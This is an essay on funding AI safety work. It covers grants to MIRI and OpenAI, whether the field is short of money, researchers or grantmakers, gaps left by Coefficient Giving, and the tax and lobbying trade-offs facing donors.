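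Later that year Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same argument as the institute, but more carefully. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky didn't see any researcher object that AIs could be tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico convinced him, and by early 2015 he regarded the risk as real. He concluded that there was no established field of experts on the risk whose silence could count as evidence against it. He also became less insistent on quick feedback after studying the history of philanthropy, in which many foundations had succeeded with little of it.

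Nearly all these reasons concern the cause. He mentioned that the institute had improved its operations, but this was a minor factor. He recommended money for it after examining its research much more closely than he had in 2012.

The institute, by then renamed MIRI, received $500,000 for general support. Good Ventures dates the grant to August 2016, and MIRI (2016) announced it on 6 September, the day Karnofsky published his essay. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed most of them, and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

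The reviewers found the work difficult and unimpressive overall, though they thought one paper was technically impressive and disagreed sharply about another. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. This resembled Karnofsky's 2012 objection that the theory might not apply to the AI that people actually built. AI has since advanced through deep learning, so this objection looks stronger than his faith in tool AI.

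MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, their verdict is weak evidence against the research, but an ordinary donor also had almost no chance of judging the research.

MIRI now had room for more funding. Its budget was about $2 million, and it could explain how it would use $3 million to $4 million a year, which would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight in supporting roles. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it because it had doubts about the research. It gave the smaller sum partly because those doubts might be mistaken and partly because it wanted more people and a wider range of ideas in a tiny field. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem and the time its staff had spent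 on the review.

Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI more money. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it granted $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, intending its total support to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review by a respected machine-learning researcher. Most of the other advice still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It added about $2.65 million in 2019, when it saw the arguments for and against much as before, and $7.7 million in 2020. Including the earlier grant, the four grants total $14.6 million.

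Karnofsky now thought that the institute's work had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable, though he hadn't decided that all his criticisms of it were wrong. He also had a fund that could make many such bets. A donor who trusts only well-tested charities could read the same review and reasonably give nothing, and Karnofsky wrote that he wouldn't necessarily consider such people unreasonable.

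### When the money does harm

A small chance of preventing extinction may justify a gift if the worst outcome is that the money achieves nothing. The case for giving is weaker if the gift could also raise the risk. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that the institute would most likely have no effect, but that any effect it had would be harmful, because it encouraged people to build agents. If he was right, the enormous value of preventing extinction is a reason not to give.

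Careless advocacy can do harm. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review concluded that MIRI's odd and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being linked with MIRI. Funding more of that advocacy might have reduced the number of people doing safety research.

Successful research can also backfire if AI companies use it to make more capable products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Several of the researchers were working on safety, including Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money and competition into the industry. The method also makes an AI better at doing what people want, and companies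 might soon have found something similar anyway. The harm depends on how much the research sped up progress, which nobody can measure with much confidence.

In the clearest case involving a philanthropist, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

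Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation working only on reducing risk. It also expected Karnofsky to encourage safety research at OpenAI and help it prepare for future policy problems. The grant page disclosed that Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave outsiders less reason to rely on Open Philanthropy's reasoning, though they don't make it wrong.

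Critics say the grant sped up AI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million would have covered nearly a third of its costs that year. A defender who had looked through messages from the time replied that without the grant, OpenAI would have gone to investors sooner.

One critic illustrated the disagreement with an urn. Suppose OpenAI pays $1 million for each draw, and each draw has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors. If OpenAI has no other money, a $30 million grant gives it a 26% chance of a breakthrough. If it can already spend the $1 billion its original backers promised, it will almost certainly succeed without the grant. So the grant's harm depends on how easily OpenAI could have got money elsewhere, and the defender had better information about that than most critics.

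The benefits are even harder to check. The same defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but was unsure how much more anyone could legally disclose. In an interview published in January 2023, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, though he credited OpenAI with setting some good precedents. That November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and directors who had been concerned about safety, including Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, lost their seats. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the grant did more good than harm, but it does show that a donor can pay for influence over an AI company and be unable to show what that influence achieved.

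A company's safety spending might also raise the risk by persuading lawmakers that they don't need to regulate it. Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A proposed law would lower it by four points and has a 50% chance of passing. If the programme reassures enough lawmakers to cut the law's chance of passing to 20%, the expected loss is 1.2 points, more than the programme gained.

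This argument works only if the law would have been effective and had a real chance of passing. Safety research can also have the opposite effect, since researchers who show that a model is dangerous give lawmakers a reason to act. A donor therefore has to ask whether the researchers she pays can publish bad news about the company.

### The same problems in a safety job

Most of these objections apply equally to people who do the work themselves. If an organisation's research is irrelevant, a new researcher there will achieve no more than a donation would. Karnofsky's 2012 criticisms of the institute were reasons not to work for it as well as not to fund it. The exception is a lack of room for more funding, because an organisation with plenty of money may still badly need another researcher.

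Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks safety work has changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he recalls that it used to mean theorising about the problem or trying to get other people to care, with little feedback. He now sees many concrete projects with clear goals, and lists 39 that he would like somebody to do. If he is right, donors and job-seekers can judge an organisation better than they could in 2012. They can check whether a team has finished a project, though it's much harder to check whether the project made extinction less likely.

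Taking a safety job at an AI company risks speeding up AI as much as giving the company a grant does, and perhaps more. A $100,000 donation would make little difference to a company that raises billions of dollars from investors, but a very good researcher could improve its products. Her presence might also reassure lawmakers and help the company recruit. Unlike most donors, she can see what the company is doing, argue against it and resign, but she may have signed an agreement that stops her from telling outsiders what she saw.

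In the same interview, with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic is managing to compete for the lead while giving priority to safety, and that people inside a leading company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. He works at Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. He also rejects the common idea that every AI company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. If he's right about that, a researcher who takes a safety job shouldn't assume that her employer would slow down if its rivals did.

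## The case that people are scarcer than money

Each of the 39 projects on Karnofsky's list needs somebody to run it, and a donation doesn't supply that person. A field can have plenty of money and still be unable to spend it well, because a project also needs a founder to start it, senior researchers to supervise junior ones, and a grantmaker who can tell whether it is worth funding.

Suppose a funder has $20 million a year for new research groups. Each group costs $2 million a year and consists of a founder, two senior researchers and six junior ones. Ten people are willing to found a group, eight senior researchers are available, and 200 juniors have applied. The funder employs one grantmaker, who has time to investigate five proposals a year.

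The money would pay for ten groups, but there are only enough senior researchers for four. The funder spends $8 million and keeps $12 million, and 176 of the 200 juniors don't get a job. Another $20 million would not change this. With two more senior researchers, the funder could start a fifth group, but a sixth would also require another grantmaker.

People who call AI safety "talent-constrained" may mean that too few people apply for jobs, that too few experienced people are available, or that funders have too few grantmakers. These are different problems. If the shortage is of experienced people, for example, training another hundred juniors would probably lead to more rejected applicants without filling the open positions.

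### Talent gaps

The idea spread among effective altruists through *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which Benjamin Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit he co-founded. He thought the movement put too much effort into fundraising and earning to give. By his definition, a cause is short of a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than adding money equal to her salary. The difference must be large because any employer who hires someone expects her to be worth more than her pay.

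AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. He expected the imbalance to grow. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, and Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of capable workers as quickly.

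Vipul Naik, whose objection appears in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, suggested that organisations complaining of a shortage of workers might be paying too little. Todd replied that higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested in the research.

His reply is more convincing over one year than over ten. Higher salaries can't produce experienced safety researchers within a year, but they can persuade engineers to retrain and attract experienced people from AI companies. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries, so it evidently thinks money can still help recruit some of the missing people.

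80,000 Hours later decided that the term had misled its readers. It explained in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* that causes are usually short of specific skills rather than talent in general. A good programmer who hears that AI safety lacks talent still doesn't know whether it lacks programmers.

### Hundreds of applicants for one job

AI safety now has no general shortage of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

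Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, counted the places available in 2026. More than 20 research fellowships had an expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in total. About seven programmes, with around 300 places, trained people for other work, such as managing programmes, recruiting staff and handling communications.

The two organisations themselves estimate that a few thousand researchers and a few hundred other staff already work in AI safety, so the training places are split in roughly the same proportion as the jobs. The count of training places alone therefore doesn't prove that researchers get too large a share.

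Their report on vacancies is stronger evidence. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. They base this on two years of running programmes, on their own hiring, and on conversations with about 30 senior people.

But their definition of "qualified" includes strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which few people outside the field are likely to have. They accept that an accountant or a lawyer usually doesn't need that knowledge. If an employer's programme managers didn't need it either, the shortage would be much less severe for that employer.

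The two organisations were also advertising a three-month residency for 15 to 30 of these generalists. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend two years bringing people into the field. Both organisations know the problem well, but they stand to benefit if it looks serious.

Coefficient Giving's recruitment in 2026 made many applicants doubt that there was any shortage of people. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding", and encouraged people to apply for one of ten or more posts even if they weren't sure they were qualified. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who now leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, said the organisation had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. More than 1,500 people had applied, according to the rejection email, which a reader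 posted below the article in June.

Another reader accused the field's employers of encouraging hopeless applications and then boasting about how many people they had turned away. This reader argued that an organisation isn't short of talent if it leaves important jobs empty after seeing even one qualified candidate. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose complaint was milder, has stopped urging friends who seem suitable to apply, because thousands of very able people put a lot of effort into applications and are then told that none of them is good enough.

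Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving often ends a hiring round with fewer people who meet its high bar than it had planned to hire. It keeps the bar high partly because weak hires take up managers' time. Jake Mendel, of Coefficient Giving's technical team, recalled in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) that he was the only candidate left when he received his offer, so the job would have stayed empty if he had refused.

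So an employer can receive 1,500 applications and still have an unfilled post, but outsiders can't check whether its hiring bar is in the right place. Rejected applicants know only that they were turned away, and the employer is assessing its own decisions. Mendel conceded that his team might be making the wrong trade-off. The best evidence would come from hiring some people just below the bar and seeing how they did. Coefficient Giving has at least begun to try out beginners through MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which offers fellows a chance to work as junior grantmakers on Mendel's team.

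### Who will supervise them

MATS is an example of money increasing the supply of people who can do the work. According to Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, it began as a side project by some students, with a $250,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and a first group of five fellows. It now trains about 100 at a time. By its own count, over 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety and security.

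In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies that MATS had picked from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and Teichman's report summarized impressions and gave no statistics.

He found that many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore prefer people who need almost no supervision, and juniors struggle to get the experience that would make them senior. Because a bad hire takes up so much of a supervisor's time, employers trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials or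 even publications.

The interviewees thought AI would raise hiring standards further. They said experienced engineers notice when an AI coding tool produces a bad design, while juniors often accept it and leave messy code that somebody has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

The 23 interviews are fairly good evidence of a shortage of senior staff, but they can't show how large it is. MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains junior researchers and acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving and two other funders. But it gains little by reporting that employers have no room for those researchers, which makes the finding more credible.

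However, employers everywhere would like to hire people who need no training. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that most industries accept that new employees contribute little for the first few months, and treat training them as an investment. AI safety organisations can be selective enough to hire only people who are useful from the first day. This is convenient for them but a bad sign for the field, because capable people who can't find a safety job may instead work on making AI more powerful at a technology company. If that's right, the field is short of employers, and therefore of people to found new organisations.

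The evidence that founders are scarce is weak. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes to support this common belief, and its author knew of no start-up programme that had published figures showing a lack of promising founders. There might even be enough potential founders but too little support for them. The review also warns that most published information about hiring comes from a few sources, chiefly MATS and the grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Posts that agree with one another may therefore rest on the same few people's experience.

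### Thirty million dollars per grantmaker

Hazell spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. He estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he put the figure together in 20 minutes and has little confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion in 2026, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

He regularly saw proposals turned down or left waiting, even though they looked good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them. He and his colleagues also had ideas for new projects that they never explored. The fortunes from Anthropic's listing could add to this backlog. The head of another philanthropic organisation told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

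The best evidence that more grantmakers would help comes from Mendel's team, which funds technical research. It made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025. Its staff tripled over roughly the same period, though it still had only three people investigating grants. The team believed its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If it had already been funding nearly everything worthwhile in 2024, the extra $100 million should have gone to noticeably worse projects.

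But the people who chose the grants also judged them, before most of the research could have had much effect. More people were also becoming interested in AI safety, so better proposals might have arrived whatever the size of the team. The growth in grants shows that new staff can move more money, but it is weaker evidence that the money did as much good.

Grantmakers also help shape the projects they fund. Mendel says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by describing the research he wants to fund and pitching ideas to researchers. One applicant, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to aim higher, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. They say they would probably not have been as ambitious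 without the grant.

Mendel picked a successful example, and the company's success with investors doesn't establish that it has made AI safer. But the example shows how a grantmaker can create something to fund when no good application exists. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving has shifted more of its attention to this kind of work, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewing grants.

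Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The announcement of the same hiring round gives a more cautious average of at least $10 million a year for each grantmaker. Both figures overstate the effect of hiring one, because a colleague or another funder would have paid for some of the projects anyway. Muehlhauser says that without the extra grantmaker the money would usually sit in an account for another year, so much of the loss is delay. If a grant made a year late does a fifth less good, for instance, delaying $30 million of grants wastes the equivalent of $6 million. That is still a large loss from leaving one job unfilled, and it is larger if the projects can't wait.

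Coefficient Giving has long been short of staff. *New roles on my team*, a recruiting post from 2023, described its teams as "heavily capacity constrained". Hazell thinks the funder has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. He explains that it is cautious because a manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out, but has more trouble checking a new grantmaker's judgement about whom to trust with a large sum.

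He adds that recent graduates are easier to find than people with perhaps six years' experience who can manage them. Muehlhauser agrees that his team can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers, though he says graduates often do well as general grantmakers. A reader pointed out that the graduates he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Teichman found the same shortage of supervisors in research.

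### Spending the money without more grantmakers

Alexander couldn't see why the money had to wait. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each do more good than harm with another $10 million. The total, $50 million, is more than Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new grantmaker's first year.

Alexander has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives people a month or two to investigate and then directs millions of dollars based on their advice. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to use this method too if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

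Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss the five individually, but he gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need money. It might be trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving. Its remaining uses for money might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or it might have found new ones since its last grant. It might also be waiting for a grantmaker to look at it. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser said the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas his new staff would spend much of their time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet.

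Doing more good than harm is a much lower standard than a funding bar, so Alexander's list doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving was making a mistake. But if an organisation that Coefficient Giving already knows and trusts is waiting in the queue, a quick extra grant looks better than leaving the money unspent. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens without knowing which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to which organisation.

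Marcus Abramovitch, another reader of the post, projected from earlier estimates that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety. With 50 grantmakers, a number within Hazell's range, there would be 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations if each has about ten staff. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. Abramovitch expected a grantmaker to be able to handle far more than that.

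A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio was the wrong one to use because what mattered was how many people could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. He said that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

He is right that the ratio matters, and judging by his figures, renewing existing grants probably couldn't keep 50 people busy. We can't tell from those figures how many new projects a larger staff would find. But $1 billion divided among 1,400 workers is over $700,000 each, far more than most of them cost to employ. Some of the money goes on computing, and the estimate of 1,400 may well be low. Even so, the comparison suggests that the field lacks people to fund more than it lacks grantmakers.

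Aaron Scher went further. He argued that when a funder has plenty of money but few strong applicants, its grantmakers have little to assess and perhaps should do safety work instead, unless they are good at creating new projects. He suspected that creating projects was very hard, and he hadn't seen evidence that it worked well enough to justify the hiring. He added that nearly everyone thinks their own team needs more staff.

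Muehlhauser reports strong success in finding founders outside his team's usual network, and Hazell says that many of the best examples are confidential. They may be right, but donors and job-seekers can't verify confidential successes. Scher's objection is harder to answer than Alexander's because the case for more grantmakers now depends mostly on a kind of grantmaking whose results are largely private.

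Funders could also ask for less proof before making a grant. A reader named Buhl had the impression that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers spend a long time forming detailed views of each proposal, and asked why the organization didn't require less evidence instead of hiring. Hazell answered in June that AI safety funders already seemed to be requiring less.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving first talked to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to bring other leading mathematicians into AI safety, and approved $10 million for him 12 days later. Grants have also become larger. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received in the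 previous four years.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and by September it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. In the spring it had expected to spend about $1 billion on AI safety and biological risks combined.

Few of the people who applied in May could have been making large grants by August, so new staff probably don't account for most of the increase. Much of it seems to have come from simpler procedures and bigger grants. The critics were right that a funder can give away a lot more money without waiting for more grantmakers, and the amount each grantmaker gives away depends heavily on grant size.

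Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is its main constraint. Its faster decisions could also turn out to be worse. The grant to OpenAI shows how much a careful funder can later be held responsible for. It will take years to find out whether the grants of August 2026 did as much good per dollar as those of 2024.

Funders can also get more judgement without hiring full-time staff. *What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes assessing projects separately from the people who would run them, so that somebody with a good idea doesn't have to be the right person to carry it out. A critic of Coefficient Giving, commenting on Mendel's post, suggested giving experienced researchers budgets to fund others while continuing their own work. The critic thought that most existing grantmakers didn't understand the hardest technical problems well enough to recognise the projects most likely to help.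 If so, hiring more people like them wouldn't get those projects funded.

Because there are too few grantmakers, a donor with $100,000 may contribute as much through her knowledge as through her money. If she gives the money to a large funder, it joins other money already waiting for someone to assess projects. She can fund a small project this month if she knows it well enough to judge it herself. She could also look among the organisations that want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, since Muehlhauser says they find it harder to raise money from anyone else.

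## The case that money is scarce where large funders do not give

An organisation that doesn't want more of Coefficient Giving's money can struggle to pay its staff even in a year when the field spends over $1 billion. Some donors conclude that the field's total spending is a poor guide to what another dollar would achieve, because most of it comes from a few funders who avoid the same kinds of work. A lobbying group may badly need $100,000 that a research institute would have trouble spending.

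### One foundation's preferences

Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures. 80,000 Hours republished the post in January 2025. Todd had just advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on a round of grants, and he listed work that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting:

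- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- questions that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as whether digital minds are sentient
- the "rationality community", including MIRI and the forum LessWrong
- programmes for high-school students

Other gaps had different causes. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American funder, and Open Philanthropy's busy staff could easily miss small or urgent grants. Todd guessed that organisations in these gaps could reach only about a quarter of the available money. In the round he advised on, he thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other applicants to get funded. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million, but it gave over $19 million and still left gaps.

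These are one person's estimates, though he had seen the applications. The withdrawals came to less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual giving across all causes. Dustin Moskovitz explained that making grants took more than money, because he also had to spend time and energy defending them. He preferred to leave causes he wasn't convinced of, such as insect welfare, to a funder who felt strongly about them.

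That is a reasonable way to run a foundation, but it's hard on a nonprofit that has no other funder to ask. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. The comparison fits farm animal welfare better than AI safety, which has several other funders.

### What has changed since

By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy groups, case by case. Meanwhile, other funders have grown. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in the summer of 2026, gives these rough figures for AI safety:

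| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | under $30 million | about $60 million |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. The direction is fairly clear, although some money appears twice and the expected figures are rough. Longview's, for example, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

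Some of Coefficient Giving's share comes from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $200 million from these donors across all causes in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount. They can fund work that Good Ventures won't, but they hear about projects from the same staff, so if the staff misjudge a kind of research, these donors won't correct the mistake.

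A second funder may share the first one's caution. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, helped build the method the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to choose grants. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he called the fund "risk averse and opinionated" about what it allows. He has since announced his own fund, Lightcone Commons, which expects to give $20 million in 2026. Moskovitz is one of its first backers, even though Good Ventures had stopped funding LessWrong.

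### What a deductible gift can't pay for

American law creates another gap. A 501(c)(3) organisation is an ordinary charity, and donors can deduct gifts to it from their taxable income. In return, it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but donors can't deduct their gifts.

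Most large donors hold their charitable money in forms suited to funding 501(c)(3) charities. A private foundation can give to a 501(c)(4) group only for non-partisan work, and it must follow special rules for monitoring how the group spends the grant. Most foundations avoid these grants because of the extra work. Donor-advised funds are also restricted. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, explains in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that most of his charitable money is in such a fund and can't go to political groups.

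An individual who hasn't yet given her money away can support either a research charity or a lobbying group. Suppose she has an income of $5 million and gives $1 million to a research charity in 2026. Under a rule that took effect that year, she can't deduct the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of her income. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves her $341,250 in federal tax, at the 35% maximum for top-rate taxpayers. The gift therefore costs her $658,750, the same as giving $658,750 to a lobbying group. State taxes would change the result, and giving shares instead of cash might too.

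People who want more lobbying say that donors can have more impact for the same sacrifice by giving to a lobbying group instead of a charity. For that to be true, each dollar the group receives has to do more than about 1.5 times as much good, because without the tax deduction the group receives a third less than the charity would have. This doesn't apply to small gifts. A person who earns $200,000 and gives $1,000 can't deduct any of it, so both kinds of gift cost her the same.

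### A hundred million dollars against $310,000

Supporters of lobbying argue that it easily clears the hurdle because the AI industry spends so much more than safety groups do. Both figures in a comparison that circulated among donors in 2026 are doubtful. It claimed that the industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000, a ratio of more than 300 to one.

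The $100 million seems to be the combined lobbying spending of 11 large technology companies on all subjects. Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes, Big Tech's lobbying* counts Snap and X as Big Tech. OpenAI spent $2.99 million in 2025. It spent a record $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, but that also covered lobbying on copyright and cloud computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

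Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* (2025) gives a closer measure of lobbying on AI. It found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, not counting the companies' own lobbyists. But some AI lobbying is done for clients outside the industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI that year, for nonprofits as well as companies, and usually on other issues too. The industry also doesn't spend all its lobbying money opposing safety rules. Anthropic, which supports some of them, has spent just over $5.1 million on lobbying since 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

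The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, which is fairly typical. Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying, AI is now a major* reports that groups focused on AI governance usually spend in the low six figures or less. But the Action Fund may not be the biggest spender among safety groups. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, puts the spending behind the lobbying team at Americans for Responsible Innovation at $2.81 million. Even if that covers everything since March 2024, the start date in U.S. Senate records, it is more than $1 million a year. It is debatable whether Americans for Responsible Innovation counts as a safety group, since it takes a position between the industry and those who warn of extinction.

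Lobbying totals also understate advocates' budgets, because much of an advocacy group's work, such as talking to journalists, doesn't count as lobbying. In the round that Todd advised on, the Action Fund received $1.6 million, about five times its lobbying total for the following year. The industry outspends safety groups by a wide margin, but these figures can't establish a ratio of 300 to one.

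The gap is much narrower in election spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who want safety rules (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). By the end of June, Public First said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Donors evidently will fund 501(c)(4) groups like this one on a large scale. But in July, safety groups as a whole had still raised far less than the industry (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

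The side with more money doesn't always win. In 2025, technology companies tried to get Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress dropped the proposal after civil society groups and important lawmakers objected, as Issue One recounts. In 2024, the governor of California vetoed an AI safety bill after intense industry lobbying. Neither case shows how much difference another $100,000 would have made.

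### Research or rules

Supporters of advocacy argue that research reduces risk only if AI companies use it, and that companies may ignore a safety technique that slows them down unless the law requires it. This is a strong argument for spending some money on advocacy, but it doesn't show that research is less needed, because lawmakers can't require a technique that nobody has invented.

Dickens thinks advocacy is far more neglected than research. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe, because he thinks nobody knows how to write a milder rule that would prevent extinction. He admits he has no strong argument for this plan and doesn't expect it to work, but the alternatives seem worse to him. A donor who is more hopeful about technical research has less reason to follow him.

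Some 501(c)(3)s do advocacy as well as research. MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US are all 501(c)(3)s that do some advocacy, and Dickens thinks all three could use more money. In May 2025, PauseAI US organised letters to Congress against the ten-year ban on state laws. A donor whose money is already in a donor-advised fund can support advocacy by groups like these.

Stein-Perlman estimates that the best gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. Only American citizens and permanent residents can make the political gifts, and the donor's name becomes public. He shares specific recommendations privately, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

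### Two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the best-known figure for the value of filling gaps left by large funders. It says that when outside donors ask for advice, Coefficient Giving can typically recommend opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gives reasons for the figure but no calculation.

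Good Ventures doesn't want to fund some good projects, such as certain conservative policy groups. Policy groups also benefit from donors who suit their audience, so a group working on European law gains credibility from European money. A dominant funder also has blind spots. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to expand its funding of technical research, and it was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some.

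It also argues that AI safety as a whole gets too little money, about a twentieth of what philanthropists give to limit climate change. This may be true, but it applies equally to Good Ventures' next dollar, so it can't explain why an outsider's dollar would do more than theirs.

Matching could explain part of the difference. Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Suppose an outside donor gives such a group $100,000 and Good Ventures adds $100,000 that it would otherwise have spent on its marginal grant. If the group is twice as good as that grant, the two gifts together do as much good as $400,000 of marginal grants. Good Ventures' share would have achieved $100,000 of that anyway, so the outside donation adds the other $300,000, three times what it would have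 achieved as a marginal grant. If the group is only as good as the marginal grant, the match adds nothing.

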